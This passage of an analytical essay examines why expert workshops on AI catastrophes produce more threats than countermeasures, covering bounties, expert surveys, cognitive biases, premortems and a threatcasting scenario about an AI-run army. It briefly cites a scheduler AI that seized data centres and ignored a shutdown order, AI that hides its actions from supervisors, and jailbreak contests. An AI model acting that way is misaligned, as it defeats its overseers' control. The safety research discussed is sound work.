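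**Bounties**, or payments to outsiders who find and report flaws, appear only in the appendix, as a question about whether AI companies should offer them. Twitter ran a contest in 2021 to find bias in the program that cropped its users' pictures. OpenAI started a bounty programme in April 2023, but it covered ordinary security flaws and excluded tricks that make a model give forbidden answers. Anthropic began paying for such tricks in 2024. In February 2025 it invited the public to break a new filter against questions about chemical weapons, and four participants got through all eight levels. Unlike a vote, such a test provides some evidence of how well a safeguard works.

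Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published an analysis whose author was unsure whether bounties would still do more good than harm as models improve, because more capable models could produce more harmful behaviour when people test them.

**Secure hardware** was the most ambitious of the five. The Oxford participants discussed a chip that would not let anyone copy a trained model off it without first deleting the original. This is fairly close to a usable countermeasure because it blocks a specific step, making more copies of a stolen model, and chip makers would have to act. The authors also noted that secure processors are much more expensive than ordinary ones and that a manufacturer might itself weaken the protection.

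No AI chip on the market is known to work like this. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, can shield a model and its data from whoever runs the machine. Companies that rent computers from others want this protection for their own secrets, and that demand is enough to explain the feature without any influence from the Oxford workshop.

The conjecture holds up fairly well. Companies adopted the defences they could implement alone and had reasons to want, while the chip that would have needed new coordination never arrived. But there are only five cases, and adoption does not show that a defence works. For example, central access to one company's model does not stop an attacker who downloads another company's model.

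### A second report that started from mechanisms

In April 2019 some of the same people held another workshop. They asked what tools an AI developer could use to prove to outsiders that it was behaving responsibly, rather than what could go wrong. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a paper with 59 authors, presents the results.

Their central idea is the verifiable claim, a statement precise enough that evidence can count for or against it. An example is "Outside testers attacked this model for two weeks before release, and here is what they found," whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test. They compare AI with air travel, arguing that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe, not because of its advertising.

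The report makes ten recommendations about institutions, software and hardware, each of which assigns a task to somebody. AI developers should try out bounties for bias and safety flaws. One or more AI companies should measure in great detail how much computing power a single project uses. Government funders should pay for more computing power for academics so that they can check companies' claims. Only the recommendation on outside audits is vague about who should act. It asks "a coalition of stakeholders" to set up a task force to study the options.

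The ten include red teaming, bounties and secure hardware, which also appeared in the 2018 report in more tentative language. They omit central access and review before publication, presumably because neither helps an outsider much in checking a developer's claims.

This is a clear improvement on two points of the yardstick: who must act and how to tell whether a measure works. But starting from mechanisms leaves unclear which catastrophe each one would prevent. An audit could confirm that a company keeps all its promises even if those promises leave out the danger that matters. The authors accept that verification is not enough, and that governments and standards bodies must also align developers' incentives with the public interest.

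The comparison also doesn't prove that future workshops should begin with tools. By 2019 the field had two more years of experience, and three of the second report's five lead authors had worked on the first, so they could build on questions they already knew.

### From a vote in a room to surveys

Larger surveys have since built on the Oxford group's two criteria, useful and tractable, and published their numbers. In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts to judge what "AGI labs" should do. These companies try to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. About half of the 51 experts who replied worked at such companies. Respondents rated up to 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

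On average, 85 per cent of respondents supported each practice and fewer than 5 per cent opposed it. Seven practices, including red teaming, outside audits of models and internal review before publication, each had 98 per cent support. Even the least popular idea, that companies should notify one another before they release a powerful system, had a slightly positive average score of 0.4. When asked what was missing, respondents suggested another 50 practices.

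The vote gave little help in choosing among the options because almost all of them won. The researchers suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, and their figures support this. The general statement that companies should put safety restrictions on their models scored 1.8, while more specific restrictions scored lower. Releasing a model in stages scored 1.3, and offering it only through a central service scored 1.2, although the statement was only that companies should "consider" this. Respondents also worked fast, taking a median of 11 minutes for the whole survey, or roughly 15 seconds per statement.

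Respondents may have been less supportive of duties that would fall on them. Those from AI companies gave the highest ratings overall, but they rated notifying a government before release lower than academics did (0.5 against 1.5), and pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities lower than the other respondents did (1.4 against 1.9). With so few people in each group, these differences could be chance.

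Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked more directly about effectiveness. They had 76 experts judge 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. They also made each expert choose a preferred combination of up to ten measures. The three leading measures were reporting safety incidents, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. Between 70 and 91 per cent of the experts, depending on the risk, thought incident reporting would be effective.

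This is better evidence than general approval, but the experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them. These conditions are the ones most likely to fail. At least 91 per cent also considered each measure technically feasible, but the survey let experts mark a measure as not feasible, so the figure may include people who just had no objection. Only 8 per cent of the sample worked in industry.

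### Ranking research by importance and tractability

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, most closely resembles the Oxford vote. The researchers listed 105 areas of technical research and asked experts to rate the importance and tractability of those they knew, from 1 to 5. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, such as more than 100 deaths. Tractability meant that another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The researchers multiplied each area's two average ratings to score how promising it was.

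| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Isolating models in protected hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 |
| Securing the supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |

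The differences in importance are tiny, so tractability determines the ranking. Security engineering ranks low because the experts doubted that $10 million would be enough. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend larger and longer programmes for it, which a funder who looked only at the ranking would miss. The pattern is also consistent with the 2018 conjecture, since protecting hardware and supply chains requires many organisations to work together.

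The exact places in the ranking mean very little, and the researchers call the results directional. They invited 515 people and got answers from 53, who mostly rated a few areas each. Only three rated the tests for help with weapons of mass destruction, which came second. If one of them had rated the area's importance 3 instead of 5, it would have fallen to fourteenth, with a score of 17.3.

A broader pattern is more believable because it runs through many areas. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities. The experts agreed most about evaluation, monitoring and detection, and disagreed most about how to put safety mechanisms into practice. They were surer about how to find a danger than how to remove it. Threat workshops have drawn the same complaint, although this group was rating research and had no participants playing attackers.

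Self-interest may have influenced the ratings. The researchers asked people to rate areas in which they had expertise, and 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. Someone who has spent years on a problem has reason to see it that way. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own work.

### What agreement among experts can establish

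Agreement among experts is good evidence that a measure is acceptable. If people at AI companies, universities and charities all support outside audits, a regulator who proposes them can expect less resistance, and a company that refuses them has to explain why. Experts can also reject a bad idea quickly. Participants at Oxford expressed substantial scepticism about proving mathematically that complex AI systems behave as intended, which may have saved others time.

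But experts can agree and be wrong, especially when none of them has seen the measure tried against a real attacker. Adding more experts does not solve this if they rely on the same reading and conversations. Schuett and colleagues took many of their statements from what AI companies already did or planned to do, then put them to a group in which about half worked for those companies. Uuk and colleagues cite that survey as a source for several of their measures, and one of their criteria for including a measure was that experts had recommended it before. O'Brien and colleagues then found that their results on dangerous capabilities matched those of Schuett and colleagues. The agreement among these three surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests would be.

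A Delphi study surveys experts over several rounds, which can remove some weaknesses of a single vote. No Delphi study of AI countermeasures seems to exist yet. The 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues covered risks, and they state that they did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. They described "pragmatic mitigations" only as cost-effective efforts by governments and companies, to avoid steering the answers, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

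One can conclude little from the answers to such a question. The experts thought these efforts would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by competition between developers from about 17 to 7 per cent, and the chance of one caused by dangerous capabilities from about 22 to 12 per cent. They may have known of good countermeasures, or the risks they rated highest may have had the most room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot separate these explanations.

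They propose a separate Delphi study on the effectiveness and tractability of countermeasures. The study would be more useful if it asked about finished proposals. Experts can easily say yes to "Should companies use filters?" A better question would be "What share of disguised requests for help with a pathogen will this company's filter miss next March, if the company spends $5 million on it?", because somebody can check the answer. The organisers could then test the filter, see which experts had predicted well, and give those experts more weight on measures that nobody can test in advance.

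## Why threats are easier to list than countermeasures are to design

The Arizona defenders had a few minutes to answer attacks that other people had worked out before the meeting. The Oxford group had more time for defence and still came away mostly with questions. There are several competing explanations for why defence lags, and they lead to different advice. Organisers can run their meetings differently if the problem is how people think and talk in groups, but a better meeting will help much less if defence is inherently harder or if the people who could act are not there.

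### One open route is enough

A defender has to guard every route into a system at once, because an attacker can choose which one to use. Suppose there are ten independent routes, and the defender has a 95 per cent chance of blocking each one. The chance of blocking all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is open. To raise the chance of blocking all ten to 95 per cent, the defender would have to fail on each route only about once in 200 times instead of once in 20.

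A red team has an advantage in an argument because it only has to describe one route that the blue team forgot, while the blue team has to show that no such route exists. In the Arizona session on cyberattacks, the red team needed only one route, an addictive video game.

The usual reply is that separate routes often share a step. People who want to release an engineered virus might get help with the design from any of ten AI models, but they all need the genetic material, and most would have to order it from a company that makes DNA. Suppose each model has a 95 per cent chance of refusing to help, and the DNA company catches 95 per cent of dangerous orders. The attack succeeds only if at least one model helps, which has a 40 per cent chance, and the company misses the order, which has a 5 per cent chance. The chance of both is 2 per cent.

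| Number of separate routes | Chance that every route holds | Chance that the attack fails if the defender also guards a shared step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.980 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.968 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.954 |

The last column cannot fall below 0.95, however many routes there are, because the guard on the shared step alone stops 95% of attacks. This holds only if nobody can bypass that step, and an attacker who owns a DNA synthesizer can do so by making DNA instead of ordering it.

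Attackers' chances shrink in a similar way. If a plan has six steps and each succeeds with a probability of 0.8, the whole plan succeeds only about a quarter of the time. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich has called this the intruder's dilemma, since a defender who notices any one step may be able to stop the rest. The defender's odds also improve if the routes are not independent. If one mistake would open all ten routes or none of them, the chance that they all hold goes back up to 0.95. But attackers can often try again, and the defence has to hold each time.

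The arithmetic therefore favours attackers in some cases and defenders in others. It explains why a defence might fail, but not why a room full of experts would think of few defences. A measure that cuts the success rate of attacks from 100 to 40 per cent is a countermeasure by any reasonable definition, and a group that dismisses it because some attacks still succeed makes its task harder than necessary.

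### A threat has to be plausible, but a defence has to work

A red team succeeds when listeners accept that something could happen, perhaps 20 years from now, which nobody in the room can check. A blue team has to persuade the same listeners that a defence would work, and many of them will remember a similar one that failed. In Arizona the organisers asked the red subgroups to explain why a defence would fail, but they asked nobody to explain why the attack would fail.

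Even a defence that works may leave little evidence that it did. Companies and governments spent a few hundred billion dollars repairing computers that might have misread the year 2000. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

Threats may get a further advantage from being told as stories. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described to 142 students a fictitious woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it. The added detail fitted the description, which made the combination seem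 more likely.

In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. The average answer was 2.2 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. Their average was 3.1 per cent, even though the first group's estimate should have included any such flood.

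At a conference in Istanbul, one group of professional forecasters put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high. No individual forecaster was inconsistent, because each saw only one version. But the invasion gave the second group a reason for the break, and a reason is persuasive even when it makes the event more specific and so less likely.

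This mistake is easy to make at an AI workshop, because organisers want detail. "An AI-assisted attack causes a blackout in Europe next year" must be at least as likely as "Criminals use AI to write malware that disables a Spanish grid operator and causes a blackout in Europe next year." The longer version is easier to picture and would probably be better received. It is also far more useful to a defender, who can look for places to interrupt the attack. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to judge likelihood.

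The experiments don't explain the whole difference, because a detailed countermeasure should benefit from the same effect. A plan in which the monitor raises an alarm, the engineer sees it and the company cuts the power is also a story made of likely steps. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people tend to overrate the chance that such a plan succeeds and underrate the many unlikely ways it could fail. A blue team working alone should therefore be overconfident. But in a workshop, the red team's job is to list those unlikely failures, and nobody challenges the threat with equal determination.

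Expertise in a subject does not seem to protect people from this error. When physicians ranked possible symptoms, 91 per cent of the answers on average broke the same rule. Some training in statistics helps if the comparison is plain. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the mistake about Linda when they rated both statements. The wording of a question can also help. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 per cent of respondents gave the narrower group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100, about a quarter did. Workshop organisers could therefore put the broad and the detailed version of a threat side by side and ask for counts.

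### Imagining that the failure has already happened

Some planners run a premortem, in which the project leader tells the team to imagine that its plan has failed spectacularly and asks each member to write down every reason they can think of. The members then read out their reasons one at a time, and the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in a short 2007 article.

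In experiments published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, as Collins points out in *The premortem*. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. The 30 per cent figure is often cited in support of premortems, but Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem*, misreports it as an improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

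The error has since grown. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* credits the 1989 study with a 30 per cent gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. A finding about the length of a list has become one about correct reasons, and then one about predicting what will happen. The difference matters for threat workshops because they already have long lists of ways to fail.

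A later study measured people's confidence in a plan. Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, according to ISCRAM's *Book of Abstracts* from a 2010 conference on crisis management. Some participants did a premortem, while others criticised the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only the cons, or did none of these. The premortem reduced confidence the most, and Collins puts its effect at about twice that of the lists. When participants then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The study doesn't show whether the plan deserved less confidence before the solutions or more afterwards, and Klein had invented the premortem.

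A 2016 experiment that Collins reports on provides better evidence that imagining failure helps with design. David Gallop and colleagues gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers the job of adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks and recommend changes to the plan, using either brainstorming or a premortem. A panel of senior academics scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, identified more of the serious problems that had surprised people in the real project, and recommended more effective changes.

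This is close to what a threat workshop needs, since judges scored the remedies separately from the risks. But the task was much easier than the ones in Arizona. A torpedo fuse has one owner and a known purpose, and the judges could compare the answers with what had happened. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US nuclear sites, reviewed 39 real premortems at the Savannah River Site and concluded that they had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. Those projects also had managers who could change the plan.

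*Problems with Premortems*, a 2021 poster by Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, describes three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less overconfident, but they also blamed the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely than others to do anything to improve their results.

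These people had a motive to make excuses because they were judging their own performance. Experts discussing someone else's AI system may lack that motive, but something similar could easily happen in a workshop. For example, participants might blame a catastrophe on competition between countries that makes companies careless. They may be right, but nobody in the room can remove that cause. A facilitator could ask for at least one cause that somebody present could change by the end of the year.

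### Talking in turn

People in a workshop usually look for ideas together. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, claimed that an average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Experiments found nearly the opposite. Researchers compared groups that talked with the same number of people working separately, and combined the separate lists after removing duplicates. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such experiments. People working separately produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used groups of only two, found no difference.

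Diehl and Stroebe then tested three possible causes: group members might let others do the work, fear criticism, or lose ideas while waiting to speak. In one experiment, they had schoolboys look for ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. The boys produced more when they were told they would be assessed individually, but most of the disadvantage of working in a group remained. Waiting turned out to be the main cause. When people sat in separate rooms but could speak only while a signal showed that nobody else was talking, they lost most of their advantage over groups. They may have forgotten their ideas while waiting, or decided the ideas weren't worth mentioning.

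The evidence on the quality of ideas is weaker. People working separately scored higher in all six experiments that added up the quality ratings of every idea, but a longer list almost automatically gets a higher total. Diehl and Stroebe found no consistent pattern when researchers used average quality or counted only the good or original ideas. A later article, *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, states more firmly that groups also produce fewer good ideas.

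In a 1969 experiment that Diehl and Stroebe discuss, two researchers told some participants that everyone else in their group had experience of brainstorming. These participants produced the fewest ideas and said they felt more inhibited, though Diehl and Stroebe suspected that they had expected the others to do the work. Under either explanation, specialists may offer fewer tentative ideas when they meet with other distinguished people.

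Brainstorming research cannot explain the gap by itself, because working in a group should reduce the number of threats and defences equally, and the boys in Tübingen were looking for solutions. But the two tasks may take place under different conditions. The Arizona participants submitted threats individually before the meeting, as far as we know without any defences, and then worked on the defences together under time pressure. If taking turns to talk reduces the number of ideas, this arrangement would have reduced the number of countermeasures but not threats. Organisers could easily change this by asking everyone to write down defences alone first.

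Choosing among proposed countermeasures is a separate problem from generating them. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, report that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones when they select the best. The Oxford group made feasibility an official criterion by voting on which ideas were useful and tractable. That is reasonable if the aim is to act soon, but countering a new threat may require an idea that looks unfeasible at first.

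Premortems may be less vulnerable than ordinary brainstorming, since people write before they speak. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found no difference between group and individual premortems in how much they lowered people's confidence in a plan to deal with a security breach. But with only 43 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and it didn't compare the quality of the students' ideas.

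### Solutions that take something away

Designers also seem to overlook solutions that involve removing something. In one experiment that Gabrielle Adams and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, participants had to strengthen a small Lego building so that it could carry a brick. Its roof rested on a single block at one corner. Participants earned a dollar if they succeeded, but each block they added cost them ten cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the single block and let the roof sit on the layer below. Only 41 per cent of participants did this, compared with 61 per cent when the instructions mentioned that removing blocks was free.

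Adams and colleagues also found that only 11 per cent of the suggestions people had sent to a new university president involved getting rid of a rule, programme or practice. The Lego experiment suggests that many people fail to think of such solutions rather than reject them, since a reminder would hardly have persuaded people who disliked the idea.

In the Arizona briefing, a scheduler took over the data centres. The company could add monitors, alarms and limits, but this is a good case for taking away the scheduler's power to assign machines to itself. The company would then have to find another way to give the scheduler enough memory, but it would have fewer things to watch.

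AI experts probably don't need much reminding, though. Critics of AI companies have called for years for pauses and for some models never to be released, and the experts in the Schuett survey also favoured pauses. These subtractions are harder to make than removing a Lego block because they take something away from somebody, who may lose money.

### Problems with no stopping point

Solutions to some problems are hard to design because people disagree about what the problem is. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, called such problems wicked and contrasted them with tame ones like a chess puzzle. A chess player knows the rules and can tell when the king is in checkmate. A city that wants to reduce crime may blame poverty, policing, drugs or schools, and each diagnosis implies a different remedy. The work also has no definite end, so planners stop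 when they run out of time, money or patience. They cannot experiment freely, because every large attempt changes people's lives and is hard to undo.

The medical adviser from Arizona is a good example. Its patients are healthier and happier, so some people would see no problem. Others would want to forbid the device, or to require doctors to practise without it for part of the year. Before anyone could test one of these remedies, people would have to agree on how much control over their lives they should keep. But everybody can agree that the scheduler should have shut down when the engineers told it to.

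Neither listing threats nor designing countermeasures has a natural stopping point, but running out of time does more damage to a design. A group that runs out of time after listing 15 threats still has those 15, while a half-finished countermeasure is unusable. This is one of the better explanations for why the same weekend produces many more threats than countermeasures.

Disagreement about the problem can also make threats hard to identify. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues drew on a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, where more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models. One of the 21 tasks was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. More than 1,000 entries succeeded, and everyone could see when one had. Friedler and colleagues argue that such attacks work much less well for a quality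 like fairness, because people will dispute whether the attacker has found a flaw.

Calling a problem wicked can also become an excuse. The policy scholars Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe argued in 2019 that wicked and tame problems differ only in degree. Even a very wicked problem may have tame parts. For example, a hospital can measure whether doctors still recognise a stroke when the machine they rely on is switched off, even though nobody can say exactly how dependent on it they should be. If the gap came mainly from wickedness, workshops should do fairly well on the tame parts. The Arizona group's answer on the cyber weapon suggests that they do not always.

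### People who can act and details they cannot share

Naming a threat usually requires nobody's permission, but most countermeasures require someone to spend money, change a product or pass a law, and that person is often absent from the workshop. The Arizona participants discussed stock exchanges with nobody from an exchange present, and the Oxford group proposed measures for governments with no government official present. Even when such a meeting produces a good idea, the participants still have to persuade people who did not hear the discussion.

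Friedler and colleagues make the same point about attacks on real models. They write that finding a vulnerability is of little use unless the organisation has a plan and resources for dealing with it, and gives its staff the power to follow through. They recommend arranging these things before the exercise starts. An AI company hosting a threat workshop could, for instance, reserve a month of two engineers' time for whatever the participants find.

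Inviting powerful people creates other difficulties. In describing premortems on government strategies, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) feared that the results might leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy. Participants could also use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This may well have made people more honest, but an unwritten countermeasure is easy to forget, and nobody outside the group can improve it. Authority also doesn't guarantee action, since governments have left recommendations from their own crisis exercises undone.

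People also have reason to prefer describing threats, since a prediction about 2040 cannot embarrass them for a long time, while a filter can fail next week. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who dismissed the doomsday arguments as science fiction, also told the Associated Press, in an article carried by CityNews, that the arguments tempt leading AI companies because they help recruit certain kinds of people. Others suspect the companies of using the scenarios to make their own work seem important. That may be unfair to individual researchers, several of whom have given up good jobs over their fears. A company with such a motive would presumably also want impressive countermeasures to show.

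Secrecy can hide the details of both threats and defences. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of two studies in which researchers had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, because it feared that someone might copy the method. The board accepted revised versions a few months later, and both papers appeared in 2012. A group that designs a defence faces a similar choice, because an attacker could use a full description of what a monitor looks for to avoid detection. When readers see only outlines of both, they may find the defence disappointing but not the threat. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

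### Two sceptical readings

The reason for the gap may simply be that organisers put defence last and give it too little time. The Arizona timetable fits this explanation but the Oxford one does not, although participants at Oxford may have suggested more than the cautious questions in the report show. Time probably matters, but it cannot fully explain the gap.

Another possibility is that people already know the defences and do not use them. On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, and Britain's National Audit Office concluded that the affected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple measures. A workshop held that April would have needed to find out why hospitals were not installing updates, rather than invent a new defence. The reasons would have included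 old equipment and overworked staff.

Many AI threats that work through ordinary weaknesses, such as stolen passwords or unscreened DNA orders, are probably like this. The argument is less convincing for an AI system that is more capable than its supervisors and hides what it is doing. Researchers have partial methods for that case, but nobody has shown that any of them is reliable.

Comparing threats with countermeasures may also be unfair, because specific threat scenarios are hard to produce too. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, described in September 2026 how hard it was to convey such scenarios, which is a different skill from thinking of them. But other people's warnings also leave out the steps that would lead to the harm. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within months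 and cause billions of dollars in damage. Some experts told the Associated Press that this was far-fetched because the internet is so divided. To settle the matter, someone would have to describe which machines the agents would capture first and how they would get from one network to the next.

If detailed threat scenarios are rare too, part of the gap disappears. People can think of "improve international cooperation" as quickly as "AI starts a nuclear war", so at this level of detail they can list countermeasures as fast as threats. Complaints about workshops often compare the name of a threat with the finished design of a defence, which will always make defences look scarce. It would be fairer to compare the number of threats that have every step filled in with the number of countermeasures that have an actor, a cost and a test. Nobody seems to have counted these for any workshop.

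### Where a better method should help

The explanations disagree about what would happen if organisers improved their methods but invited the same people to discuss the same threats.

| Explanation | Would a better method help? | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need only one open route | Yes, where routes share a step | Map the routes before discussing defences, for example with a fault tree |
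| A threat must be plausible but a defence must work | Yes | Give the threat a critic, and ask for the probability of both |
| Groups lose ideas while people wait to speak | Yes | Have everyone write down defences alone first |
| People overlook removals | A little | Ask what the owner could remove or leave out |
| The problem has no agreed definition | Only for its tidier parts | Pick a part where success is measurable |
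| The people who could act are absent or unwilling | Hardly | Change the guest list and set money aside in advance |
| Defence comes last on the agenda | Yes | Start with defence, or give it a separate day |
| Defences exist but nobody adopts them | Not if the method only produces new ideas | Study why the owners have not adopted them |

Most of the evidence for the hopeful answers comes from students or small engineering problems, so it is uncertain how well it applies to AI catastrophes. A direct test would not be expensive. Organisers could give 40 small groups the same fully described scenario, such as the one about the scheduler. In half of the groups, members would write down countermeasures alone before talking, and in the other half they would not. Half of each set would also include a manager with a budget to carry out one proposal. Judges would score the proposals without knowing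 which group wrote them, and a year later someone would check which ones the managers had carried out.

If the groups that wrote first had better proposals, organisers would have an easy remedy. If their proposals were better but only those from groups with a manager led to action, who was invited would matter more than the method. If all 40 groups did badly on a scenario as clear as this one, the difficulty would more likely come from designing defences than from how people hold meetings.

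## Threatcasting, or planning backwards from an imagined attack

In May 2017, nine weeks after the workshop of attackers and defenders, Arizona State University hosted another meeting about the dangers of AI. This time every group had to plan a response to its threat, though the plan could still be a bad one. Each group filled in a workbook with questions about what defenders should do, who was responsible, and what had to happen within four and eight years.

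Threatcasting dates from 2007. The futurist Brian David Johnson adapted it from a technique for imagining what people would want from future technology products, as he and Natalie Vanatta explain in *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?*. Johnson later directed the university's Threatcasting Lab. Vanatta, an Army officer and mathematician, worked on the method at the Army Cyber Institute, a think tank at West Point.

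Backcasting is the part of threatcasting that produces countermeasures. Planners normally backcast from a future they want. If they want a city to run on renewable power by 2040, for example, they work out what it must have built by 2030. Participants in threatcasting start from a future they want to avoid. This should make the task easier in one respect, because a defender may need to break only one step of an attack, while the city needs every step of its plan to succeed.

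### How a session works

Before a session, the organisers choose a few themes and collect short talks by experts. The Threatcasting Lab's *Threatcasting West, 2017* (2017) lists six talks, including a public lecture by the writer Sam Harris on losing control of AI. The 47 participants came from organisations such as the Secret Service, Army Cyber Command, Intel, Lockheed Martin and Capital One, so several worked for institutions that might have to respond to the threats.

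The session begins with research synthesis, in which groups of three or four people note the main points of the talks, decide whether each is good or bad news, and suggest what "we" should do about it. In *Threatcasting*, Vanatta and Johnson (2018) count 90 points from the six talks of May 2017. Each group then rolled a 20-sided die to select one point from each talk, which kept people from picking only points that suited their own picture of the future. The lists allowed about 9.4 million combinations, and the groups wrote 22 futures. A theme that appeared in several futures may therefore partly reflect which points the dice happened to select.

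The group next writes a story about a specific person and place, in which the person meets the threat ten years from now. They describe the event first as this person experiences it, then from the attacker's side, including the obstacles the attacker must overcome and the partners and training the attack requires. Vanatta and Johnson chose ten years because most political administrations, executtives' appointments and current projects will have ended by then, which frees participants from loyalty to them. The drawback is that many of the people who could act now will have left their jobs before anyone can blame them for the result.

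The next step is backcasting, which produces gates, flags and milestones. Gates are actions defenders can take to disrupt the threat, reduce its harm or recover from it. Flags are events outside defenders' control that signal the threat is getting nearer. Milestones are what should be done within four years and within eight.

After the workshop, four researchers read the workbooks separately for 30 days so that no dominant personality could sway the others. They then met for a day to agree on the main threats and themes, and spent another 60 days on research and writing. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017), the resulting public report, includes the workbooks in an appendix, so readers can trace a countermeasure from the group that proposed it to the published recommendations, which they can't do for the February workshop.

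### The billionaire and the robot army

In one group's story, "Revenge of the Luddites", an American technology billionaire named Gill Bates is building an AI that distributes electricity efficiently in cities. A childhood friend runs a university in a small, wealthy Middle Eastern state, which offers Gill tax relief to move there. Gill arrives in 2024 with a team of American researchers, and they train the AI on data about neighbouring countries' electricity grids.

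By 2027 the friend has been passing the technology to the government, which wants to control all the oil in the region. A small automated force attacks a neighbouring country and hits exactly the parts of its grid whose loss will cause the most havoc. Gill recognises the AI's work and asks the United States for help. The government then invades a second country, and the AI begins to choose targets it never learned about in the laboratory.

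The group also considered what could have stopped the state. The state lacked experts in AI and robotics, so it needed Gill. It also needed a manufacturer willing to keep a secret, because people might become suspicious if a factory started building tanks without seats.

The workbook lists three gates, three flags and six milestones. The table shows all three gates and the milestones most relevant to the story.

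| Proposal | Step it would break | Who must act, according to the group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify AI research with both civilian and military uses | The state turns Gill's research into a weapon unnoticed | The US government, the international community and academia | No agency, and no rule for what counts |
| Secure critical infrastructure and add backups | The attack blacks out a neighbouring country | Governments around the world | No priorities or budget |
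| Make AI research open and collective | None | AI researchers and governments | Gives the state the expertise it lacks |
| Restrict Americans' weaponisable AI research abroad, by 2022 | Gill's team moves | The United States | No agency, and "weaponisable" could cover almost anything |
| Limit the development and export of military hardware that could become autonomous, by 2022 | The state equips its army | Not stated | Needs agreement among arms exporters |
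| Build kill switches into technology that could become a weapon, by 2026 | The army continues its attack | "We" | Nobody decides who holds the switch |

Five of the six would interrupt a step in the story, which is better than most of the proposals from Arizona or Oxford. But none has a cost, a test or a named person who would have to explain a failure. The "responsible party" column is a good idea, but the group's entries were so broad that they covered most of the world. Another group, whose story had a drug cartel finding vulnerable teenagers through social media, did a little better when it assigned oversight to three US agencies, "etc.", but for people's growing dependence on technology it entered "Everyone, decentralized".

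Vanatta and Johnson call the gate on open research "aspirational". In this story it could do harm, because a state could get the research freely without having to lure Gill. It is also hard to reconcile with the group's own milestone of restricting what American researchers do abroad. A red team would probably have noticed both problems, but threatcasting assigns nobody to attack the gates, although moderators do question the groups about how plausible their futures are.

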